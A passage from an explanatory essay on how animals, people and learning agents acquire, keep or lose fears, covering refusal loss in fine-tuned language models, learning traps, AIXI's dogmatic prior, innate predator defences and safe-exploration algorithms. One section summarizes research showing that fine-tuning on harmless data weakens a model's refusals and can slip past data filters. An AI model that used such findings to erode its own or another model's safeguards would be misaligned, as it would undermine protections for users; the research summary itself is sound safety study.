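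The fear model preserves what the agent learned from catastrophes, but the danger store is empty until the first one happens. In a video game, the player gets another try after losing a life, but a robot destroyed by its first fall would never use its danger store. Somebody also has to tell the algorithm which events count as catastrophes, and in a video game, losing a life is a convenient label.

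### Language models that stop refusing

Chatbots can lose caution in a similar way. Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Other people then often fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. If the examples are all arithmetic problems, none calls for a refusal.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on harmless data. The data covered school mathematics, judging whether film reviews were positive, and computer code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that mathematics training also made two other small models substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples did more damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the rate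 of unsafe answers sometimes reaches its highest level after as few as 100 harmless training examples.

Models that stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning may not have forgotten what is harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting and tries remedies from continual learning, which studies how to train networks on new tasks without losing old ones. *When Safety Routing Breaks* argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns caution into a refusal, which would explain why people can often restore the refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) likewise cites evidence that a model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. If so, these models still represent the danger but have lost the response to it, the reverse of the dogs that kept jumping after they seemed to lose their fear.

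Other explanations concern where the caution is stored. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the model's parameters, so later training can easily overwrite it. The paper adds that a developer can filter openly harmful examples out of the training data, but this filter will not catch a harmless example that happens to weaken refusals.

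These experiments used small open models, so they do not establish how much caution the leading models would lose. People also chose the training data, whereas in the hill game the DQN's store lost its falls because the DQN avoided falling. In both cases, however, training on ordinary successful work gradually weakened a response that the work never required.

### The cat and the cold stove

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never do so again, but will never sit on a cold one either. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the hot stove effect after this mistake. People and organizations often seem to dislike risk and resist change. The paper showed that this could come from ordinary learning, by repeating what went well, as well as from their character, which is how researchers usually explain it.

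Suppose a new restaurant randomly serves a meal worth +3 points half the time and a meal worth −1 point otherwise. A visit is worth +1 on average, while eating at home is worth 0. A diner tries the restaurant and keeps returning unless the average of all their meals there falls below zero. Half of all diners get a bad first meal and never come back. A few more give up later after a run of bad meals, so about 54% of diners end up permanently avoiding a restaurant that they would, on average, have enjoyed.

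Excessive optimism corrects itself. If a restaurant serves meals worth +1 and −3 equally often, a diner with a lucky first meal comes back, has worse ones, and eventually stops going. Learners therefore tend to discover that they have been too optimistic, but not that they have been too pessimistic. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the argument to learners that try a disliked option less often without giving it up completely.

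### Good beans that nobody eats

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) looked for this pattern with a computer game called BeanFest. Players had to survive on a planet that contained only beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and eating one either added or removed 10 units of energy. Players also lost one unit every turn, so they could not survive by refusing every bean. They found out what a bean did only if they ate it.

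In the first experiment, 88 students saw 36 beans three times each and then judged which were good and which were bad. They correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. Students who mistook a bad bean for a good one ate it and discovered their error, but those who mistook a good bean for a bad one avoided it and went on believing it was bad.

In the second experiment, with 208 students, half of the players saw what each rejected bean would have done. These players learned about good and bad beans equally well, so the difference came from missing information rather than from bad experiences making a deeper impression. But even players with full information tended to judge new beans bad if they looked about equally like good and bad ones.

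The sizes of the gains and losses also mattered. In a later experiment, some players gained 10 points from good beans and lost 2 from bad ones, while others gained 2 from good beans and lost 10 from bad ones. The first group accepted beans on 73% of turns and the second on 63%, and the second group ended up with more false beliefs about good beans relative to bad ones. Caution is sensible when losses are large, but it also leaves more fears untested.

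### A rule that is too simple

A diner needs bad luck to be wrong about the restaurant, but Rich and Gureckis (2018) showed in *The limits of learning* that people can form stable false beliefs even when luck plays no part. They called such a belief a learning trap. A learner in this trap misses some reward but, unlike a learner in the traps defined earlier, can still do better by trying something else.

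*Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021) describes and repeats an earlier task in which people collect honey from cartoon bees. The 16 kinds of bee differ in their legs, wings, bodies and antennae. Only bees with a certain combination of two features are dangerous, such as those with both six legs and a striped body. People lose 3 points for approaching a dangerous bee and earn 1 for approaching a friendly one. Avoiding a bee earns nothing and gives no information.

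A player who has been stung a few times may notice that all the bees that stung had six legs, and stop looking at bees' bodies. Half of the six-legged bees are dangerous, so approaching one loses an average of 1 point, and avoiding them all seems wise. This player never gets stung again, but earns only 8 points from one bee of each kind, while a player who knows the full rule earns 12. The 4-point difference comes from six-legged bees with spotted bodies, which the player who avoids six legs never approaches.

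Fewer than 25% of Rich and Gureckis's participants learned the full rule when they had to approach a bee to see the result. Most of those who saw the result whether or not they approached learned it. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 215 new participants. They also found that people were much more likely to learn the full rule when most bees caused a small loss and a few brought a larger gain, perhaps because frequent losses made them pay closer attention.

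In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), people also estimated how dangerous the beehives were. The true share of dangerous hives was 25%. People who had seen every outcome estimated 28.2% on average, while those who had learned only from hives they approached estimated 35.8%. In a computer simulation, a learner that could narrow its attention to one feature also fell into the trap, but it avoided the trap when it received the same amount of information about randomly chosen bees. The learner's own choices had caused the problem by leaving out the bees that would have corrected its mistake.

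Trapped learners have few ways out. Hayes, Young and colleagues, in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (2025), note that several of Rich and Gureckis's attempts to prevent the trap, such as making each bee more distinctive, had failed. They had more success when they let trapped players watch a virtual player who followed the full rule, without showing whether that player won or lost points. Nearly 40% of the trapped players then discovered the rule for themselves. Children may be less likely to fall into the trap. According to *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, young children explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better. But exploring means getting stung more often, which is acceptable when a sting only takes away a few points.

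### A fear that evidence cannot reach

Even a perfectly rational learner with unlimited computing power can make such mistakes. The first section mentioned a prior that keeps AIXI, an idealized learner of this kind, following an arbitrary policy for fear of hell. Leike and Hutter, who constructed this prior in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call it the dogmatic prior, and their proof shows why evidence never weakens it.

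AIXI starts with a mixture of all the worlds a computer could simulate, each with some weight. Call this mixture ξ, and let π be any policy that a computer can carry out, such as "never turn left". Leike and Hutter define a second world, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent obeys π and pays nothing forever after the first disobedience. They then give the agent this new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

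If ε is 0.01, the agent begins by thinking that the world with hell in it is 100 times as likely as the ordinary one. Bayes' rule says how observations should change these odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation in ν ÷ probability of the observation in ξ)

While the agent obeys, both worlds give every observation the same probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is always 1, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million observations.

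If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, then turning left is worth 0 in the world with hell and at most 1 in the ordinary one. Its expected value is therefore at most 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.0099. So the agent will never turn left as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.01, even if turning left would actually bring it a hundred times as much. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a similar result for a different class of worlds by giving each world a heavily weighted twin that punishes disobedience.

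The dogmatic prior is contrived, and no designer would choose it on purpose, but the same step with Bayes' rule applies to sensible fears. Suppose a learner stays away from cliffs, and nothing it can see from a safe distance depends on whether falling is deadly. Its observations are then equally probable whether or not falling is deadly. An agent that fears cliffs and an agent that fears left turns can both truthfully report that they have avoided what they fear and never come to harm. Neither the agents nor anyone else can tell from these records which fear is justified.

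Leike and Hutter mention two remedies, adding deliberate exploration or making the agent optimistic about what it has not tried. Either would remove the fear of left turns, but could also lead the other agent to go over the cliff.

### When an untested fear is worth keeping

A learner's fear of cliffs should stay untested, because a fall is irreversible and a learner that insisted on evidence would die. But the cliff example doesn't establish which other fears should also stay untested.

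Imagine a robot that earns 50 points a day and expects to work for another 10,000 days. It avoids a certain bridge because it fears that the bridge would collapse under it. If the bridge is safe, using it would earn the robot one extra point a day, or 10,000 in all. If the fear is justified, crossing once would cost the robot the 500,000 points it would otherwise earn. Let p be the probability that the fear is justified. On average, testing the bridge pays if

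(1 − p) × 10,000 > p × 500,000

which is true if p is below about 2%. A robot that thinks the probability is 10% should stay away, and one that thinks it is 1 in 1,000 should cross. The robot's own record of avoiding the bridge says nothing about which figure is right.

Averages can mislead here too, as they did with the delivery robot in the first section. Suppose there are 100 such bridges, and each independently has a 1% chance of being deadly. Testing any one of them looks worthwhile by the calculation above, but a robot that set out to test all 100 would have about a 63% chance of being destroyed. A cautious designer might therefore set the threshold much lower than 2%. If no gain can make up for a catastrophe, the threshold falls to zero, and the robot can't test any fear that has any chance of being justified. It could then hardly act at all, since almost every action has some tiny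 chance of disaster.

Holding back can also be deadly, as with the puppies that would starve rather than eat horsemeat. So the reply works best for fears that come from a reliable source and do little harm when obeyed. A robot that avoids a bridge because an engineer measured cracks in it has a reason to set p high. A robot that avoids the bridge because its battery once went flat nearby has no such reason, although the two may behave identically for years.

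### Exposure with a supervisor

A supervisor could give a machine a kind of exposure therapy, for example by putting the canal-side delivery robot from the first section in a harness and letting it drive along the edge. If the robot has been keeping ten metres from the water for no good reason, it can learn that two metres is enough. By the rule of three, it would again need 300 trips without a slip to show that the risk is at most about 1% per trip, but the harness would let it survive any slips.

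Because nothing bad happens when the harness catches a slipping robot, an ordinary learning algorithm might learn that slipping is harmless. The supervisor therefore has to record each caught fall as if it had destroyed the robot, just as Lipton and colleagues recorded each lost life as a catastrophe. The robot also has to be able to detect whether it is wearing the harness. Otherwise a hundred safe falls could teach it to ignore a danger it was right to fear. The passenger with tranquillizers had the opposite problem of learning too little from a safe flight.

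The robot therefore learns from the exposure how often it slips, but the supervisor has to supply the knowledge that water would destroy it. In BeanFest, players with full information lost their false fears because the experimenters already knew what every bean did. Supervised practice can help with forgetting for the same reason. A developer can keep showing a model examples of requests it should refuse, but this only covers dangers that somebody has thought to include. If the supervisor does not know about a danger, the harness may not protect against it, and the robot may first face that danger for real during the exposure.

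## Defences that are present before any experience

A wild mouse has no supervisor to keep it safe while it practises escaping from owls. Robert Bolles argued in *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970) that it cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error either. Laboratory animals get many trials and a warning signal that stops when they respond correctly. An owl gives no such signal before it attacks, so no signal stops to reward the mouse for escaping, and the mouse seldom gets enough attempts to learn.

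Bolles concluded that an animal's defences have to work the first time it needs them. He called them species-specific defence reactions. The usual ones are fleeing, freezing and fighting, and he thought a frightened animal does little else. It may still have to learn that a signal means danger, but it does not have to learn how to respond.

This explains why some avoidance responses are much easier to teach than others. Krypotos and colleagues report that rats learn to avoid a shock much faster by running than by moving their tails, and faster by running in a wheel than by rearing up in it. Pigeons readily peck a key for food but have difficulty learning to peck one to avoid a shock, according to *decline of old assumptions*, a page on the history of learning theory. The theory may also explain why Solomon's dogs learned to jump a barrier so much sooner than they learned to lift a paw, since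 only jumping takes a dog away from the danger, as fleeing would.

Animals eventually learn some unnatural responses. Bolles argued that this happens because the shocks punish running and freezing until the animal does something else. Critics replied that fear comes in degrees, and that his theory does not specify how much fear restricts an animal to its built-in reactions.

An animal also needs to choose between these reactions. In *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, Fanselow (2018) argues that the choice depends on how close the animal is to being caught. A rat that may meet a predator on the way to food changes when it eats, one that has noticed a predator freezes, and one under attack leaps about unpredictably. The kind of predator also matters, since gazelles let hyenas come closer than cheetahs before they run.

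In reinforcement learning terms, these reactions are policies that an animal has before it learns anything. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, call such hard-wired policies perhaps the most important shortcut for a learner that cannot work out how much exploration is worthwhile. However, in experiments where an animal's automatic reactions conflict with the actions that would earn it more, the animal often reacts automatically anyway.

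### Learning from deaths in the population

These policies come from natural selection, which also works by trial and error, but an error kills one animal while its relatives go on breeding.

Suppose that hawks kill 20% of the mice that ignore a growing shadow before they can breed, but only 10% of the mice that run from one, and that young mice behave as their parents did. In each generation, the odds that a mouse is a runner change as follows:

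new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.8)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule in the previous section, with the probability of surviving in place of the probability of an observation. If one mouse in 1,000 initially runs from shadows, 99% of mice do after about 98 generations. No mouse learned to run from shadows in that time. Mice killed by hawks could not learn from the attack, and many of the survivors never met a hawk.

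Selection also acts against false alarms, because a mouse that runs from every passing cloud has less time to eat. We should therefore expect innate defences to respond to fairly specific signs of danger.

### A dark shape overhead

Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, tested this with a box that had a screen for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. A mouse explored the box for ten minutes under a plain grey screen. Then a black disc appeared above it and grew to ten times its width in a quarter of a second, roughly as a bird diving at the mouse would. The expansion repeated 15 times.

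Most of the first ten mice ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three began to run within 250 milliseconds, before the disc had finished growing. Other displays rarely had this effect. None of the mice fled within a second when a white disc grew or shrank, or when a disc darkened without changing size. A black disc growing on a screen below the floor did not make them flee either. A disc that grew ten times more slowly produced no quick escapes.

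The reaction develops after birth. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* (2022), Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura showed a similar disc to mice of different ages that had never seen one. Of the 12 mice tested at 16 days old, 11 never ran to shelter. At 21 days, mice escaped on about 18% of trials, and at 28 days on about 66%. The researchers also kept some mice in darkness for the fourth week of life. These mice froze more often than mice kept in similar boxes with normal lighting, and escaped on only 22% of trials, compared with 54%. So mice need some experience of light, which is harmless, for the reaction to develop normally, but they don't need any experience of hawks.

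Fanselow doubts that most fears are innate in even this sense. He accepts that the reactions are built in, but thinks that animals learn most of what sets them off, and learn it so fast that experimenters miss it. Rats freeze after their first electric shock, but not if the shock comes the moment they enter the box, because they have had no time to connect the box with the shock. This suggests that pain alone does not trigger freezing. Rats also do not freeze if they enter a chamber at the same moment as a cat. Fanselow also cites experiments in which a motorized Lego robot with jaws lunged at rats looking for food. The rats defended themselves at the first encounter, although evolution cannot have prepared them for such a robot.

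The robot experiment shows that rats do not need an inborn picture of each predator. But they may still have an inborn response to anything large that rushes at them, including hawks and robots. Fast learning also has to start from something the animal already finds bad, such as a shock in a laboratory experiment. The disc never hurt the mice, so their first escape is hard to explain unless the growing shape itself alarmed them.

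### The smell of a meat-eater

Mice can detect unseen predators by smell. Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues (2011), in *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey*, looked for a chemical that would reveal many kinds of predator. They found one, 2-phenylethylamine, in bobcat urine and measured it in 123 urine samples from 38 mammal species. The concentration was above 2 micromoles per litre in 18 of the 19 carnivore species and in none of the 19 other species.

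They then put a smell in one corner of a square arena and measured what share of a ten-minute test each of 12 rats spent in that quarter. A rat indifferent to the smell would spend about 25% of its time there.

| Smell in the corner | Share of time in that quarter |
|---|---|
| Water | 26.7% |
| Benzylamine, a closely related chemical | 29% |
| 2-phenylethylamine | 8.0% |
| Lion urine | 5.2% |
| Coyote urine | 4.6% |

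To test whether the chemical mattered in the natural mixture, Ferrero and colleagues used an enzyme to remove it from diluted lion urine. The rats no longer significantly avoided the urine. When the researchers put the chemical back, full avoidance returned.

A detector for one by-product that many carnivores share needs much less genetic information than separate detectors for each species, and it could warn an animal about predators its ancestors never met. It also gives false alarms. In *The olfactory hole-board test in rats*, rats avoided the urine of a mona monkey, an omnivore, as well as that of a puma. Animals also do not always respond to the warning. The field study *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food* found that wild rats in a familiar place kept collecting food despite the scents.

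### Babies at the edge of a cliff

Falling is an obvious candidate for an innate fear. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk reported experiments with the visual cliff, a table with a clear, solid top. A patterned surface lies directly under one half of the top and about four feet below the other half, so the table seems to end in a drop. Gibson and Walk concluded that human babies and other young animals avoid the deep side as soon as they can be tested. But a baby has to crawl to take this test, so the babies who avoided the drop already had some practice moving around.

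*The role of locomotion in psychological development*, a review of later research, argues that this practice makes babies wary. Mothers report that babies who have just started to crawl will go straight over the edge of a bed, and that they begin to avoid drops two to four weeks later. Depth perception does not explain the change, because babies can see depth months earlier. Falls do not explain it either, because babies who have fallen more are little or no more cautious.

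According to the review, babies who move themselves around come to rely on sight for balance. As they crawl forwards, the floor and walls stream past the edges of their view. At a drop the nearest surface is far away, so this streaming almost stops and the baby feels unsteady. To test whether movement is the cause, researchers randomly chose some babies who could not yet crawl and let them drive a small motorized cart with a joystick. When later lowered onto the table, the babies who had driven the cart showed a greater difference in heart rate between the deep and shallow sides than those who had not. The effect depended on how strongly a baby swayed when the side walls of a small room moved, which measures how much the baby used sight for balance.

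Moving around cannot be the only route to wariness, because some babies without a cart in the same experiment also responded strongly to the moving walls, and these babies showed more signs of wariness. *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights* reports that mice trembled noticeably on their first visit to an open platform if it was at least about 10 centimetres high. In the dark, the height made no difference. But these mice had walked before, and that experience may have prepared them.

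Neither side of this dispute thinks babies have to fall to become wary of heights. If the review is right, what a baby learns from ordinary crawling, which is survivable, makes it cautious about a fall that could kill it.

### Animals that lost their fear

Selection keeps a defence in place only while the danger continues to kill. Conservationists in Australia moved northern quolls, small spotted marsupials, to an island without their main predators. *The perils of paradise* (Jolly, Webb and Phillips, 2018) compared their descendants, 13 generations later, with mainland quolls. Mainland quolls avoided the scents of cats and dingoes, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met either predator. The island quolls showed no sign of recognizing the scents.

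This is a very fast change. If the share of wary quolls fell from 99% to 1% in 13 generations, the formula for the mice implies that wary quolls left about half as many offspring as bold ones each generation. Chance may also have contributed if only a few animals founded the population.

Other defences have lasted far longer. According to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past*, some California ground squirrels still recognize rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years apart from them. One explanation is that any remaining predator preserves an animal's defences in general, including some against predators that have gone. *What Need for Speed?* reports a pattern that fits this idea. Lizards sprinted fastest on islands with cats or martens, slower on islands with only other kinds of predator, and slowest on islands with no predators. Another possibility is that a defence persists if keeping it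 does little harm to the animal's survival or reproduction.

A new defence can take a long time to evolve. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that mainland bandicoots, whose ancestors had lived with dingoes for about 4,000 years, avoided dogs, but Tasmanian bandicoots did not, after about 200 years with dogs. Many species do not get that long. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* estimates that 95% of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 happened on islands, largely because tame animals were vulnerable to new predators and human hunters.

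### How genes can refer to something the brain has not learned yet

A growing shadow and a chemical in urine are simple signals that a small circuit can detect, but many dangers have no such signal. A person can fear death on reading a letter from a hospital, although nothing about the paper or the ink is alarming. Fanselow objects to innate recognition of every threat because it would put a "fantastic load on the genes", but limited space in the genome is not the only problem.

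Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). A baby has no concept of death. The concept forms later, as the brain learns about the world, and probably in different neurons in different people. The genome therefore cannot contain an instruction to connect those neurons to the ones for fear. Turner concluded that genes cannot directly specify many human values and biases, which must instead develop through learning from simpler beginnings.

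In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, proposed how those simpler beginnings could work. He divides the brain into a large part that learns almost everything from scratch and a smaller, mostly hard-wired part, which includes the brainstem and has its own crude senses. Those senses cannot recognize a hawk, but they can provide a training signal that helps the larger part learn to recognize one.

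When a dark shape grows overhead, the hard-wired circuit makes a young mouse run. Meanwhile, the learning part of its brain is representing other things, such as the outline of the bird, a screech and the open field, and it might learn which of these tend to come before the circuit's alarm. The outline or the screech could then be enough to make the mouse run, even if nothing is growing overhead. The critic in the actor-critic algorithm similarly learned to expect shocks from a warning light. For the mouse, the alarm takes the place of the shock, so it can learn about hawks without a hawk ever touching it.

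Byrnes's account is compatible with Turner's, because it doesn't require the genome to locate the concept of a hawk in the brain. It is also compatible with Fanselow's fast learning, as long as a few triggers are innate. The baby at the edge of the cliff could be another example, if the genome supplies only a dislike of feeling unsteady and the baby learns which places cause that feeling.

Such detectors miss dangers they cannot sense. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and breathing it does not produce the feeling of suffocation that a build-up of carbon dioxide does, so people can die of it in their sleep. A detector can also respond to the wrong thing, and the learning part may then attach the fear to whatever else was present. Some fears attach much more readily to certain things than to others, which may limit such mistakes.

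### An evolved instinct for a machine

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) gave an artificial agent an instinct by copying the division between evolution and individual learning. The agent is a point that moves around a flat arena with four danger zones. It has to find one of four goals that it cannot see, and learns where the goal is only from a reward that increases as it gets closer. It loses 10 points for each step inside a danger zone.

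The agent has two neural networks. The policy network learns during the agent's life by trying out somewhat random movements. The instinct network never changes during that life. Both receive the agent's position and readings from eight sensors that detect nearby danger zones. At each step, the policy network proposes a movement *p*, and the instinct network produces a movement of its own, *i*, and a number *s* between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. The agent then makes this movement:

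movement = s × p + (1 − s) × i

If *s* is 1, the policy network has full control. Suppose the policy network outputs a move of 0.08 to the right, towards a danger zone, while the instinct network outputs a move of 0.06 to the left and sets *s* to 0.25. The resulting move is 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.06 = −0.025, which is 0.025 to the left, away from the danger zone.

An evolutionary algorithm finds the instinct in four steps:

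1. It creates 480 agents with different starting networks.
2. Each agent explores for 2,000 steps in search of one goal, updates its policy network, and makes one more attempt without random movements. It then returns to its original policy network and does the same for the other three goals.
3. The algorithm scores each agent on how close its final attempts came to the goals, minus the penalties for every step in a danger zone, including steps during exploration.
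4. The best 10% become parents of the next generation, which inherits their original networks with small random changes.

An agent does not pass on what it learns in its lifetime, so only networks that make learning both quick and safe do well. Grbic and Risi then compared the best evolved agent with several alternatives, with 20 repetitions each. A distance score nearer to zero is better.

| Agent | Distance score | Entries into danger zones |
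|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy, with no instinct at any stage | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Evolved with an instinct, instinct then switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct with a random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning from a random start | −13.3 | 75.9 |

The second row shows that evolution could make agents safe without a separate instinct. But those agents often failed to reach the goals, so the instinct's advantage was that it let an agent be safe and still learn. The instinct only partly protected a policy it had not evolved with, cutting violations by a little over half. The danger zones were in the same places throughout, so the experiment does not show whether the instinct would work in a new layout. If evolution continued in an arena without danger zones, random changes could gradually destroy the instinct, as the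 quolls lost theirs.

### A cautious policy to fall back on

A designer can also start with a complete policy that is safe but not very good. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, SOOPER, that lets a new policy explore and hands control to the safe one when necessary. The safe policy might come from a simulator or from recordings of earlier behaviour.

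The designer assigns a cost to harmful events, such as hitting an obstacle, and sets a budget for the total cost of a run. SOOPER also learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, including how unsure the model is about each situation. Before every action, it makes this check:

cost so far + predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy < budget

The prediction is deliberately pessimistic, because SOOPER adds an extra cost wherever its model is unsure. Imagine a car with a budget of 10 that has already used 4. The model predicts that a sharp turn, followed by cautious driving, will cost another 3, and adds 5 because the car has never driven on this part of the track. The total is 12, so the cautious policy takes over. After more driving nearby, the addition for uncertainty might fall to 1. The total is then 8, and the car may try the turn. (The full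 formula also gives later costs less weight.)

Between runs, the new policy trains inside the learned model. An imagined run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would get from there. The new policy therefore improves by finding safe ways to do better than the cautious one. It also receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain, which makes the model more accurate and gradually allows more actions to pass the check.

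Wendl and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, SOOPER stays within the safety limit throughout learning with high probability, and that its average regret shrinks towards zero. In five simulated tasks where conditions differed from those in which the cautious policy had trained, it stayed within the limit every time. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a target. The car stayed within the limit during training, and afterwards earned about twice as much reward as the cautious policy.

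The proof assumes that the cautious policy is already safe in every version of the world that the designer considers plausible. It also limits only the average penalty per run, so it does not rule out a single disaster. An average is a sensible measure for a car that bumps into tyres. If one accident would destroy the car, the designer would have to set the penalty for an accident very high and the allowed average very low, and SOOPER might then hardly ever leave the cautious policy. The method also learns over many separate runs with a reset between them, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

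### Who has to meet the danger first

The evolved agent entered a danger zone only once in 20 tests, but evolving it involved many more mistakes. In each generation, 480 agents took 2,000 exploratory steps for each of four goals, or 3.84 million steps in all, and the algorithm could identify a bad instinct only by letting agents make mistakes. These mistakes were harmless because the agents were simulated. A company that evolved delivery robots beside a real canal would have to pay for the robots that fell in, and it could not accept such accidents if the robots might also knock people into the water.

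A simulator can provide the accidents instead, but only the kinds its makers included. Somebody also has to mark them as accidents, as with the fear model in the previous section. If a designer leaves out a danger, neither an evolved instinct nor SOOPER gives the agent any reason to avoid it.

Selection also works only if some animals survive the danger. Hawks can make mice more cautious over the generations because they catch some mice and miss others. A catastrophe that kills the whole population at once leaves no better-adapted animals to breed. For example, nobody could have inherited good judgement about whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

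## Why some dangers are learned more easily than others

A mouse can inherit a fear of growing dark shapes because diving birds have always looked much the same from below. Poisonous food is harder to recognize in advance because no single taste marks every poison, and a rat that refused all unfamiliar food could starve. But a rat can inherit a readiness to learn some lessons faster than others. Unlike the fixed reactions in the previous section, this bias has little effect until something bad happens. A rat may drink sweet water and ignore a flashing light for weeks, and the bias shows only when the rat falls ill and starts to avoid the water but not the light.

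### Bright, noisy water

In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia was studying how low doses of radiation affect rats. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the rats drank less than usual in the radiation chamber, where the bottles were plastic, but drank normally from the glass bottles in their home cages. Perhaps the plastic gave the water a faint taste, which the rats had learned to connect with feeling ill.

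Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested which cues rats connect with which harms. Their rats drank saccharin-sweetened water from a spout, and every lick also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or a lithium injection then made some rats ill, while others received a shock to the feet. After several rounds, the experimenters tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

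| Harm | Sweet water | Water with light and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Strong aversion | Little or no aversion |
| Shock | Little or no aversion | Strong aversion |

Which cue the rats avoided depended on whether they were made ill or shocked. If rats just noticed tastes more than lights, the shocked rats would have avoided the sweet water too. A stronger effect of illness on learning doesn't explain the result either, because the ill rats would then have avoided both cues.

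Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers wanted more treatments and others fewer, so he and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets, with pellet size replacing the light and noise. Rats that received shocks learned to avoid pellets by their size, while rats that became ill learned to avoid them by their taste.

Critics had a better objection, that the experiment had no control groups. Illness might make a rat wary of all tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of all lights and noises, without the rat connecting any cue with any harm. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but wear off within hours. They then exposed each rat once to either the light or the taste, followed by illness or shock. The next day, each rat received the other harm with no cue, so all of these rats had experienced both. When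 tested days later, rats almost completely avoided a taste that had come before illness and a light that had come before shock. Rats that had received the taste before shock or the light before illness showed no sign of learning.

An adult rat might also have learned from its many meals that feelings in the stomach tend to follow tastes. Domjan and a colleague therefore tested one-day-old rats. Their eyes and ears had not opened yet, so the experimenters used the feel of a cardboard floor instead of a light. Pups that became ill avoided the taste, and pups that received a shock avoided the cardboard. They could not have learned this difference from meals, though experience in the womb could still have contributed.

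### A sauce that tasted foul for thirteen years

Martin Seligman, whose theory of avoidance by expectation appeared earlier, had a similar experience, which he describes in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980). In 1966 he had steak with béarnaise sauce for dinner and vomited about six hours later. From then on the sauce tasted foul to him, but the steak and the white plates didn't bother him. He soon learned that a stomach flu was going around and that the sauce probably hadn't made him sick, but he still disliked it thirteen years later.

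In 1970, most learning theorists assumed that an animal could connect any cue with any outcome about equally well. Seligman argued that year that evolution has made each species prepared for some associations, unprepared for others, and contraprepared for a few, which it can hardly learn at all. *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971) applied this idea to human fears. If people are prepared to fear what threatened their ancestors, phobias should concern a limited set of things, start after as little as one bad experience, be hard to extinguish, and resist argument.

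Phobias concern a limited set of things. Ohman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, describe three studies of 206 patients in London, Sri Lanka and Scotland. Raters judged, on a scale from 1 to 5, how dangerous the object of each patient's phobia would have been to people before modern technology, and most phobias scored 4 or 5. People commonly have phobias of snakes and heights, but not of hammers or electrical outlets. But children also hear more frightening stories about snakes than about hammers, so separating inheritance from upbringing requires learners that have never heard of a snake.

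### The edited videotapes

Unlike wild monkeys, monkeys raised in a laboratory usually show no fear of snakes until they have watched another monkey react fearfully to one. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) investigated whether laboratory-raised monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey, or only certain things.

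Researchers filmed two monkeys reacting with extreme fear to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the footage to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or brightly coloured silk flowers. In both versions the monkey made the same grimaces and avoided the food in the same way, so the only difference was what seemed to frighten it. The tapes also showed the monkey calmly reaching over wooden blocks to take food.

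In the first experiment, 22 laboratory-raised monkeys watched either the snake tapes or the flower tapes in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each monkey saw a total of 144 one-minute scenes of fear. The experimenters tested the monkeys before and after the sessions by putting a toy snake or flowers in an open box with food on a ledge behind it. They measured how long each monkey took to reach over the object, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as clutching the cage.

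Before watching the tapes, both groups reached quickly over all the objects. Afterwards, monkeys that had watched the snake tapes took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block, and showed more distress. Monkeys that had watched the flower tapes reached over the flowers as readily as before.

A second experiment, with 20 other monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. This time each tape showed a monkey that appeared terrified of one toy and calm with the other.

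| What the monkey on the tape seemed to fear | What the watchers feared afterwards |
|---|---|
| Toy snake | Toy snakes |
| Flowers | Nothing new |
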